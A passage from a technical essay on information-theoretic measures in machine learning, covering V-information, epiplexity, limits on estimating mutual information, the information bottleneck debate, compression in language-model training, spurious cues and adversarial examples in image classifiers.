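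A very low PVI can be a sign of a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the language model BERT on sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, then examined the ten test sentences with the lowest PVI and judged some of them to be mislabelled. For instance, "Cynthia chewed" was labelled ungrammatical and had a PVI of −3.51 bits, although "chew" doesn't need an object.

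To find out what makes a dataset easy, they removed parts of the input and trained BERT again. They did this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the label says whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Three equally common labels have an entropy of 1.585 bits. The average PVI for each label, in bits, depended on what BERT received:

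| Label | Both sentences | Both, with the words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 |
| Neither | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 |
| Contradicts | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 |

Shuffling the words in SNLI removes only about 6% of the usable information, though word order often decides whether one sentence follows from another. The hypothesis alone provides almost half of that information. A reader can't judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the people who wrote the hypotheses must have left clues to the labels in their wording. SNLI is easy for BERT partly because many examples can be answered without comparing the two sentences.

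In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) use V-information to track how text changes when machines start reading it. They studied over six million product listings on Etsy, using GPT-5-mini as a shopping agent that selects or rejects listings, and trained a Llama model to predict its decisions from the text. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions, over 40% of the largest increase possible. The agent's decisions became easier to predict from the text, but it did not necessarily select more listings. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information that people could use. Sellers may have adapted to AI systems on purpose or copied successful listings, and the data can't show which.

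### Is the choice of family arbitrary?

An obvious weakness of V-information is that someone has to choose V. Researchers who study the hidden layers of networks often choose linear classifiers, mainly because they are simple. The choice can change the conclusion. On a set of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.724 bits of information usable by BERT, with 0.490 bits (68%) in 50 offensive words. Zhang and colleagues used DistilGPT2 on the same dataset and found 0.649 bits in the posts, with 0.563 bits (87%) in a set of offensive words. The share of usable information found in offensive words therefore seems to depend on the model, though differences in method may explain part of the gap.

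One reply is that mutual information also depends on a choice of family, and that its choice, all functions, is often unhelpful for neural networks. A trained network is usually deterministic, and if all its layers are also reversible, each has exactly as much mutual information with the label as the input does. The same is true when the weights are random, so mutual information can't show what training has changed. Measuring the information a linear classifier can use can show this.

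Some researchers keep Shannon's measure but add noise to the layers' values or round them into bins. The result then depends on the amount of noise or the width of the bins, and that choice is just as arbitrary. The result may still capture something real, because a layer that squeezes two values close together makes them harder for later layers to separate.

In many cases, the application determines which model family to choose. If an engineer is going to put a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, linear classifiers are the right family. Someone who wants to know whether a particular language model can use a dataset should fine-tune that model. People lack a natural family to choose only when they ask how much usable information an input contains in general.

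A harder problem is that a family may contain good predictors that nobody can find. A large enough network could store the key to the encrypted emails in its weights and decrypt each one before classifying it. V-information is therefore high if V contains every setting of the weights, even though no training run would find this one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* similarly criticizes V-information because it can limit the time a predictor takes to run but not the time needed to find it. We can restrict V to predictors that training can reach, but then V also depends on the training method and the amount of data.

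A learner may also have too little memory to use the information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a proof by Raz about learning which digits of a random binary string determine whether a label is odd or even. The learner needs either memory that grows with the square of the number of digits or exponentially many examples. Each example gives an equation, and solving for 100 digits means storing about 100 equations of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits.

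### Lower bounds but no upper bounds

A classifier that saves bits on fresh labels shows that the inputs contain information about them. Suppose the labels yes and no are equally common, the classifier never gives a label a probability below 0.01, and it saves an average of 0.5 bits per label on 10,000 fresh labels. Each label takes between 0.01 and 6.64 bits to encode, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the true average saving is at least 0.42 bits with 95% confidence. The mutual information is at least as large as the true average saving, however the classifier works.

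A classifier may save no bits on the labels even when the inputs contain information about them. Encrypted emails contain as much information about the labels as the originals if the sender uses one key for all of them, but none if the sender encrypts each email with a new random key as long as the email itself. A learner that can't break the cipher saves nothing in either case, and trying more classifiers of the same kind wouldn't show which case it is. The failure of every known method therefore doesn't rule out mutual information as high as the label's entropy, H(Y).

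Other kinds of evidence can provide an upper limit on the mutual information. If labels are noisy, we can sometimes get two independent labels for the same input, for instance by repeating a measurement. With the nine-in-ten test, two labels for the same test result would differ 18% of the time. For yes/no labels, H(Y|X) in bits is at least twice this rate, or 0.36, so the mutual information is at most 0.64 bits. Its true value is 0.531 bits. This limit doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict the labels, because the rate of disagreement measures the noise directly.

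Even lower bounds become hard to establish when the information is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that calculates a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the bound it reports will almost always be at most

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

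With 10,000 samples this is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. The limit exists because we can't tell from a small sample how many outcomes are possible. If we draw 10,000 times from ten billion equally likely outcomes, we will almost certainly see no repeats, and the same is true for a trillion trillion outcomes. Ten billion equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 33 bits, so a method that avoids overestimating in both cases can't report more than that. We would need about 10^44 samples to certify 300 bits of mutual information.

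This limit hardly matters for ordinary classifiers, because even a label with 1,000 possible values has less than 10 bits of entropy. It becomes a problem when both variables are complicated, such as images and their captions. McAllester and Stratos suggest training two models, using their cross-entropies to estimate H(Y) and H(Y|X), and subtracting the second from the first. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. If the model for H(Y) is poor, the estimate will be too high, as with the family whose estimate was 2.65 bits for a 1-bit label.

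In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) agree that no method works for all finite datasets. But they argue that neural networks can estimate mutual information accurately if a few hidden variables account for the relationship, the network is flexible enough to represent those variables, and there are enough samples to resolve how they are related.

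They tested this by passing 10 hidden variables through fixed random networks to produce 500-dimensional data with known mutual information. With unlimited data, the better neural methods recovered the true value, except for one with a built-in maximum of about 7 bits. A method based on linear correlations failed. With limited data, the estimate on the training samples kept rising past the true value without any sign that something was wrong, while the estimate on held-out samples rose and then collapsed. They therefore stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point. This rule is sensible but doesn't guarantee a lower bound. Encrypted emails would still defeat the method, because the network couldn't recover the hidden variables, however few there were.

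### Epiplexity

V-information measures how much an input helps a limited learner predict, but not how much the learner has to absorb in order to do so. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published in January 2026, proposes a measure of the latter. It uses a two-part code for the data X in which the model is a program P, and allows only programs that run within a time limit T:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\big\{|P| + E[-\log_2 P(X)]\big\}$$

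Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and X is usually a complete dataset. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, written S_T(X). The rest of the code length, the average of −log2 P*(X), is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that a reader with limited time can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that reader. A conditional version for labels lets the program read the inputs.

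Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probabilities. A string such as 010101... has little of either. The output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, has no more Shannon entropy than the seed. But if the generator is secure, its output has almost as much time-bounded entropy as coin flips, since no fast program can predict it. (The existence of secure generators is a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography.)

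The measure is meant to resolve three apparent paradoxes. One concerns deterministic processes, which can't increase information in Shannon's theory. Yet AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from little more than the rules and a fixed algorithm, and its network contains megabytes of weights.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* illustrates this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Language models received a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps, with 100 million tokens of data for each rule. The starting row determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero for every rule. The results for a limited learner were quite different:

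| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour) | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Cell XOR (left neighbour OR right neighbour) | Medium | High |

After 48 steps, rule 15 has only shifted the row by 48 cells, which a model learns quickly. The models made no progress on rule 30. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways, and the models kept improving as they learned more of these patterns. The formulas for rules 30 and 54 are the same except that two cells swap places, so the length of a rule does not indicate how much there is to learn.

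The second paradox is that the order of the data affects what a model learns, although in Shannon's theory the total information is the same whether we learn X or Y first. The experiment used records of chess games, with either the moves followed by the final position or the reverse. The reverse order is harder because inferring the moves from the position is difficult, while working out the position from the moves is routine. With enough computation, the harder order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on the harder order were about as good at chess puzzles as those trained on the easier one, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

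One experiment contradicts the third idea, that a model can learn no more than the process that generated its data. The data came from four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden from the model. Generating such data is easy, but predicting it requires working backwards to the hidden cells. If h cells are hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and the models' loss approached h bits, as expected. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, and for small h the measured epiplexity grew too. The models had to learn a way of working backwards that the generating program didn't contain.

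More computation can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, a model that could work through the intermediate steps did worse than one that predicted the final row directly, until the first model had enough computation. Its epiplexity then fell abruptly, probably because it had learned the short rule and could apply it.

### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. It is closely related to excess description length, but here a larger value is considered a good property of the data. Requential coding gives a more rigorous estimate, but takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. For both estimates, researchers look for the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total description for a fixed amount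 of computation. By the requential estimate, over 99% of the information in a large collection of small images was random, and ordinary web text had more epiplexity than the images or chess games.

The area under the loss curve can overestimate or underestimate epiplexity because it is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary. The argument behind it also doesn't guarantee that a program of that length would run within the time limit.

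Another problem with the formal definition is that it limits how long a program may run, but not how long it would take to find. A program with the key to the encrypted emails written into it could be short and fast, so the labels would have low time-bounded entropy even though no learner could predict them. The theorem about pseudorandom generators avoids this problem by drawing the seed at random, so no program can contain it in advance. Estimates from real training runs largely avoid it too, because training wouldn't find the key.

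The amount of structure proven to exist is also small. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, that logarithm is only about 20. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

The main practical hope is that training on data with high epiplexity produces models that do well on new kinds of tasks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* warns that this isn't guaranteed, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a particular task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the idea "largely untested". They trained one language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy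 on seven tasks, but with only five points this is weak evidence (p = 0.05). They then selected data during training to increase epiplexity. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. For models a tenth of the size, the gain over the earlier method was only 0.1 percentage points.

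*PRECOCIAL* (2026), by other researchers, tests epiplexity on language models that train on the output of small computer programs before they train on Wikipedia text. Across different sources of programs, higher epiplexity went with better predictions of the Wikipedia text (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, where lower is better), while the unpredictability of the programs' output had almost no relation to the quality of the predictions. But epiplexity was less useful for comparing similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions.

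## Compressing the labels and compressing the inputs

Researchers use "compression" for two goals. So far Alice has been compressing the labels for Bob, who already has the inputs. Other researchers compress the inputs. Suppose Bob is short of disk space and must replace each photograph X with a short summary Z, from which he will later predict the label. He wants Z to keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else in the photograph.

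The two compressed lengths can move in opposite directions. With ten equally common digits as labels, if the photographs determine the labels, Alice needs no bits per label, but Bob's summary needs 3.32 bits per photograph to preserve the digit. If the photographs carry no information about the labels, Alice needs 3.32 bits per label and Bob can discard the photographs.

Dubois, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues (2021) show in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* how many bits Bob could save. An image may take about a megabyte to store, but a detailed caption of about a kilobyte is enough for typical classification. If the labels depend only on the number of heads in 1,000 coin flips, that number takes about 6 bits to store on average, compared with 1,000 for the complete sequence. They trained a compressor to keep only the information that survives changes such as cropping. On ImageNet,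 it used over 1,000 times fewer bits than JPEG without making classification less accurate.

### The information bottleneck

Maximising I(Z;Y), the information the summary keeps about the label, doesn't tell Bob what to throw away. By the data processing inequality, no summary can have more than I(X;Y) bits of it, and the untouched photograph already has that much. The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced around 2000, therefore charges for every bit kept about the input. It maximises

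$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

where β is the price per bit, between 0 and 1. The summary may include some randomness, but it can depend on the label only through the input.

A summary is *sufficient* if it loses no information about the label, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is *minimal sufficient* if no other sufficient summary has a smaller I(X;Z). For example, suppose each input consists of the nine-in-ten test result and a random ten-bit patient number.

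| Summary | Information about the input (bits) | Information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Test result and patient number | 11 | 0.531 |
| Test result | 1 | 0.531 |
| Copy of the result with one error in ten | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The test result is a minimal sufficient summary. Adding the patient number would add ten bits to the summary but no information about the label. If β is 0.55, the faulty copy scores about 0.03, the exact result −0.02 and an empty summary 0, so blurring the result improves the score. As β rises from zero, the best summary is an increasingly noisy copy of the result, and from 0.64 upwards the best summary is empty.

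Encrypting the test result with a fixed key would change neither quantity, so the objective, unlike V-information, doesn't reward a summary for being easy to use.

### When the input determines the label

In many datasets each input has only one correct label. Even if the labels are noisy, each photograph usually appears only once in the training data, so the photograph determines the label there. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) found that the bottleneck behaves oddly in such cases.

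The trade-off curve gives the largest possible I(Z;Y) for each value of I(X;Z). A summary Z can't have more information about the label than it has about the input, or more than H(Y). When the input determines the label, the best summaries reach the lower of these two limits. For ten equally common digits, H(Y) is about 3.32 bits, so the curve rises by one bit for every bit kept about the input, up to a corner at 3.32 bits, and is flat after that.

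Bob can reach any point on the slope by recording the correct digit with probability α and otherwise leaving a blank, which is a slightly simplified version of their construction. His summary depends on the photograph only through the digit, so it has 3.32α bits of information about the photograph and the same amount about the digit.

The usual objective can't trace this curve. Since I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Z),

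$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z) \le (1-\beta)\,I(Z;Y) \le (1-\beta)\,H(Y)$$

The label itself reaches this maximum for every β, so the optimum is at the corner for every β strictly between 0 and 1. At β = 0 all points on the flat part tie, and at β = 1 all points on the slope tie. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest squaring I(X;Z), which gives I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)². On the slope, the best summary then keeps 1/(2β) bits, so β = 0.25 gives 2 bits and β = 0.5 gives 1 bit.

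They tested both objectives on MNIST, using a network with a noisy two-neuron layer as the summary. As they varied β, the usual objective produced only three kinds of result: no compression, ten tight clusters (one for each digit), or a single cluster containing everything. The squared version produced ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

But the clusters weren't meaningful. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared the third. Other runs grouped the digits differently. Any grouping that puts two digits in their own clusters and the other eight together keeps about 0.92 bits, so the objective is almost the same for all of them.

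A representation's place on the curve also doesn't show whether it has found any useful structure. Sorting the digits into 0–4 and 5–9 keeps one bit about both the photograph and the label. So does recording the exact digit at random 30.1% of the time and leaving a blank otherwise. Both summaries are optimal, and they sit at the same point on the curve.

Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that later layers of an accurate classifier can discard more information about the input, but not information about the label. If the network classifies every training case correctly, its last layer must contain all H(Y) bits of information about the training labels, and so must every earlier layer. All these results hold approximately when the input almost determines the label.

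### When the labels are noisy

Tegmark and Wu (2019), in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, study binary classification when the input may not fully determine the class. They first replace each input with a number W, the probability of class 1 given that input. This loses no information about the label, and a well-trained classifier approximates W well. They then sort the values of W into a few groups and record only which group each input's value falls in.

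In their simplest example, the input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, which tend to be high for class 1 and low for class 2. The classes are equally common, and the pair has 0.471 bits of information about the label. Their formulas give these results for two ways of grouping W:

| What the summary records | Entropy of the summary (bits) | Information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether W is above 0.5 | 1 | 0.350 |
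| Whether W is below 0.25, above 0.75 or in between | 1.58 | 0.415 |
| The exact value of W | Infinite | 0.471 |

Recording only the more probable class loses a quarter of the information, but the lowest possible error rate is still 16.7%. With the third group, Bob also knows which cases are doubtful. So when labels are noisy, a longer summary can be useful even if a shorter one already gives the best guess.

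A linear penalty still misses many of the best groupings, because the trade-off curve dips between good groupings. The dips occur because Tegmark and Wu allow only deterministic summaries. Switching at random between two groupings would fill them in.

They also estimated that CIFAR-10's photographs of cats and dogs have about 0.697 bits of information about which animal they show. The estimate relies on the outputs of a trained ResNet-18, so the photographs may well contain more.

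### The dispute over compression during training

In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks learn by solving the bottleneck problem layer by layer. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported observing this in small networks trained on the 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs. To estimate mutual information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 bins and recorded only which bin the output fell into.

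Training seemed to have a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the labels, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which they lost information about the inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of cases at a time. They argued that this compression helps networks generalise.

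*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) disputed all of this. The original networks used the tanh function, which limits outputs to between −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced it with the more common ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared. They also found that compression occurred without random batches and that some networks generalised well without compressing.

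They traced the effect to the bins. As training increases a tanh neuron's weight, its outputs move towards −1 and 1 until almost all fall into the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops to about one bit. But tanh is reversible, so the exact outputs still determine the inputs.

The argument became heated. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), one reply during the public review said that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

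### What the measurements track

In many networks, the disputed quantity, I(X;Z), can't change during training. If the inputs vary continuously and a layer computes a continuous function of them without noise, I(X;Z) is normally infinite, because an exact real number can hold unlimited information in its digits. If there are finitely many inputs and each produces a different Z, I(X;Z) equals H(X). For the 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits in every such layer.

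Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this holds for tanh networks with almost any weights. When they made the bins smaller, the measured values approached 12 bits and the apparent compression vanished. (ReLU can destroy information, since it maps all negative values to zero.)

They concluded that the binned measurements track clustering. Suppose a neuron receives four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from the other. If its outputs fall in four different bins, the measured information is 2 bits. If training moves the three outputs from the same class into one bin, it falls to 0.811 bits. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) similarly argues that bins wider than the gaps within each class but narrower than those between classes make a network appear to have kept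 only the label.

To make the information finite, Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the neurons during training and use. A little noise barely affected accuracy. The noisy networks made 50 or 51 errors on MNIST's validation images, compared with 50 for an ordinary network. I(X;Z) then measures how well later layers can distinguish inputs despite the noise. It fell during training in some cases, and its changes followed the clustering.

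Later results are mixed. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adapted their estimates to each network's range of outputs and found compression even without functions such as tanh. The amount varied greatly with the initial weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists further studies that found compression, including one of a large image classifier on CIFAR-10. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the evidence for a compression phase as inconsistent and notes that compression can occur even when a network generalises badly.

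Memorisation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 coin-flip labels and its last hidden layer keeps only the label for each training input. This layer is minimal sufficient on the training data, although the network has learned nothing about new cases. Yang and colleagues cite a similar example and explain that the usual bottleneck objective assumes the rule for turning inputs into summaries was fixed in advance, whereas training fits that rule to the data. Kawaguchi and colleagues had therefore added a term for how much the rule depends on the training set. This term can count the memorised labels, and Yang and colleagues show that it is at most the description length of the network's parameters.

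### Language-model training as lossy compression

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in large language models. They used the OLMo2 models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Here the input is the text before a given point and the label is the text that follows.

They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each copy. For every token (a word or piece of a word), they compared the direction of the model's internal vectors with 100 random directions and assigned each vector mostly to the closest ones. To estimate how much information the vectors held about the input, they measured how much more concentrated these assignments became among places in the text with the same current token, or with the same few preceding tokens. They estimated the information about the output in the same way, but grouped places by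 the tokens that followed.

The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters went through both phases. They first gained information about the output, and later lost information about the input, at about the time their prediction loss levelled off. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but never compressed much.

They also compared 47 finished models from six families. They divided each model's information about the output by its information about the input, and called this ratio its "optimality". The ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while information about the output alone had a correlation of only 0.08. The ratio didn't predict how well models followed precise instructions. They also measured how well each model's vectors distinguish answers people preferred from ones they rejected, and this had a correlation of 0.76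 with average performance.

These results are good evidence that the geometry of the models' vectors changes in a regular way and is related to ability. They are weaker evidence that the models approach optimal compression. The true trade-off curve was too hard to calculate, so Conklin and colleagues used the line where the two amounts of information are equal, and they acknowledge that the true curve can be lower. For the nine-in-ten test, no summary has a ratio above 0.64. The faulty copy also has a higher ratio than the exact result (0.60 compared with 0.53), although the copy contains less information about the label.

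The line isn't a strict limit when the input is represented by the current token alone, because the model's vectors also depend on earlier tokens. They could in principle contain more information about the next token than about the current one.

The estimates also depend on blurring the vectors, as the earlier ones depended on bins. According to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), different prompts lead to different internal states, from which the prompt can be recovered. If so, the exact information about the whole prompt doesn't fall during training. Conklin and colleagues' "forgetting" would then mean that distinctions between prompts become small compared with the blur but don't disappear.

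### Why label compression doesn't depend on the outcome

Alice's message depends only on the network's output probabilities. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that give identical outputs for the same inputs but differ in measured information about the input. Alice could use any of them and send the same number of bits.

The nine-in-ten test with patient numbers shows that the two kinds of compression can vary independently:

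| What the hidden layer keeps | Confidence of the output | Information about the input (bits) | Bits saved per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result and patient number | 0.9 | 11 | 0.531 |
| Result only | 0.9 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Result and patient number | 0.9999 | 11 | −0.329 |
| Result only | 0.9999 | 1 | −0.329 |

Ordinary cross-entropy training corresponds to a bottleneck with β = 0, so it doesn't reward a network for discarding any of its input. The same is true of training a language model to predict the next token. Any compression of the inputs results from how the model reaches a low loss, and the loss doesn't penalize a model that keeps information it doesn't need.

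Evidence that networks do or don't compress their inputs therefore can't settle whether label compression is the right goal. Input compression might still be a good way to reach that goal, for instance if discarding irrelevant detail helps a network learn from few examples. We could test this by training networks with and without a penalty on I(X;Z) and comparing how many bits they need to encode the labels of new examples.

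## When the labels are the wrong thing to predict well

A classifier that saves all of I(X;Y) compresses the labels as well as the inputs allow. It can still fail in use, even if all errors are equally bad, because the saving is measured on labels collected in one setting. Those labels may contain mistakes, or they may correlate with clues in the inputs that are missing in other settings.

### Cues that stop working

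Suppose Alice's photographs show cows and camels in equal numbers. The background, grass or sand, agrees with the label in 95% of the training photographs but in only 50% of those the classifier meets in use. The animal's shape agrees with the label in 90% of both. If the two cues go wrong independently, the best classifiers for the training data give these results:

| Cues used | Bits saved per label in training | Bits saved per label in use | Errors in training | Errors in use |
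|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.531 | 0.531 | 10% | 10% |
| Background | 0.714 | −1.198 | 5% | 50% |
| Both | 0.829 | −0.140 | 5% | 50% |

The background-based classifier still has a confidence of 0.95 on new data, but only half of its predictions are correct. Alice needs 0.074 bits to send each label it predicts correctly and 4.322 bits for each one it gets wrong, an average of 2.198 bits per label. Without a classifier, she could send each label in 1 bit.

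The classifier that uses both cues gives the true training probabilities, so no classifier can save more bits on the training distribution. When the cues disagree, it gives the animal that fits the background a probability of 0.679. Its answers therefore always match the background, and in use half of them are wrong. Its output still carries 0.531 bits about the new labels, because it gives a different probability for each combination of cues. Refitting those four probabilities on labels from the new place would recover all of these bits.

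The training distribution doesn't show which cue will last. The same photographs are compatible with a future in which the background still agrees with the label 95% of the time and the shape only 50%, and the background would then be the right cue to use. Mutual information is a property of one joint distribution, so it can't distinguish that future from one in which the shape is the cue that lasts, and neither can a test set drawn from the same photographs.

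Labels from several places can help us find reliable cues. If the background agrees with the label 98% of the time on one farm and 92% on another, while the shape agrees 90% of the time on both, the shape looks like the safer cue. Pooling the farms would hide this, since the background would agree 95% of the time overall.

### Cues that a classifier ignores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues describe a classifier's goal as maximising the mutual information between the labels and the network's class scores, the raw outputs that softmax turns into probabilities. They argue that training with cross-entropy works toward this goal but gives "no incentive to explain all class-dependent aspects of the input".

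To show what a network leaves out, they built a reversible one, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. A few of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier doesn't use the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network classified about as well as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. Searching for such images also worked on ResNet-152, which isn't reversible, though the scores matched only approximately.

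These constructed images don't come from the training distribution, so the failures are compatible with saving every available bit on real photographs. If S stands for the class scores and N for the unused numbers, the information in the image splits in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(N;Y|S) = I(N;Y) + I(S;Y|N)$$

Training with cross-entropy pushes I(S;Y) towards I(X;Y). When the two are equal, I(N;Y|S) is zero, so the unused numbers add no information about the label beyond what the scores provide. But I(N;Y), the information they alone carry about the label, can still be as large as H(Y). When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the unused numbers, it did better than the one that used the scores.

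Their remedy is a loss that also pushes I(N;Y) towards zero. They train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train the network to make that classifier fail. They tested this on MNIST digits with an added cue, either a single pixel whose position gives the label or a background texture that goes with each digit. In the test images, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

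| Planted cue | Network | Loss | Training error | Test error without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0% | 73.8% |
| Pixel | Reversible | Cross-entropy | 0% | 57.1% |
| Pixel | Reversible | New | 0.02% | 34.7% |
| Texture | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0% | 87.8% |
| Texture | Reversible | Cross-entropy | 0.18% | 73.7% |
| Texture | Reversible | New | 0.53% | 60.0% |

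The pixel supplies all 3.32 bits of the label, so the digit's shape can't shorten the code further. Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the new loss with a different network. On the reversible network, the new loss lowered the error by 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the texture. These are large reductions, but the network still misread a third of the digits, an error rate most people wouldn't accept.

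The remedy also has a theoretical gap, because the second classifier gives only a lower bound on I(N;Y), and pushing down a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the quantity itself falls. The unused numbers could hold the label in a form that this classifier can't decode, as the encrypted emails do. Jacobsen and colleagues recognise that their method depends on a tight bound. They checked for leftover information by constructing images as before, and with the new loss, changing the unused numbers altered a digit's style but not which digit it was.

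They also prove that the scores keep all the information about the label after certain changes of distribution. They require that the unused numbers don't become more informative and that the scores don't become more informative in combination with them. The theorem also needs the image to stay as informative as before, because replacing every image with noise would satisfy the two stated conditions and leave no information at all. Even when all three conditions hold, the classifier may give wrong probabilities, as the one that used both shape and background did.

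### Cues that are predictive but fragile

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace many such errors to patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if some correlation remains after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

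$$E[y\,f(x)] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\Big[\min_\delta\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is robust.

In their main experiment, they altered a photograph of, say, a dog very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to a complete training set, so that nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network learned from these images and took its test on normal photographs with correct labels:

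| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

By Fano's inequality, if a network has 63.3% accuracy on ten equally common classes, its predictions carry at least 1.2 of the 3.32 bits in each label, on average. The fragile patterns therefore carry information about the labels of new images, and training a learner to minimize the bits needed to encode the labels rewards it for using them.

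Some of the 63.3% may come from visible features. Gabriel Goh showed that these still correlate slightly with the randomly chosen labels, enough for a small amount of test accuracy. This can't explain the last row of the table, where the visible features point to the wrong class. If every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call normal dogs cats.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features don't explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" because they seem to be blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test of usefulness than accuracy on the original task. Under this test,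 a network must be able to learn good general representations from fragile features alone.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are connected to features people recognise from patterns that are accidents of the dataset. This matters for label compression because a fragile cue can still predict the label in new settings. A faint texture of real fur, for example, would still predict "cat" in any country, even though an adversary can erase it. A sandy background survives small changes to the pixels, but it stops being useful for predicting "camel" when the camels are photographed in a zoo.

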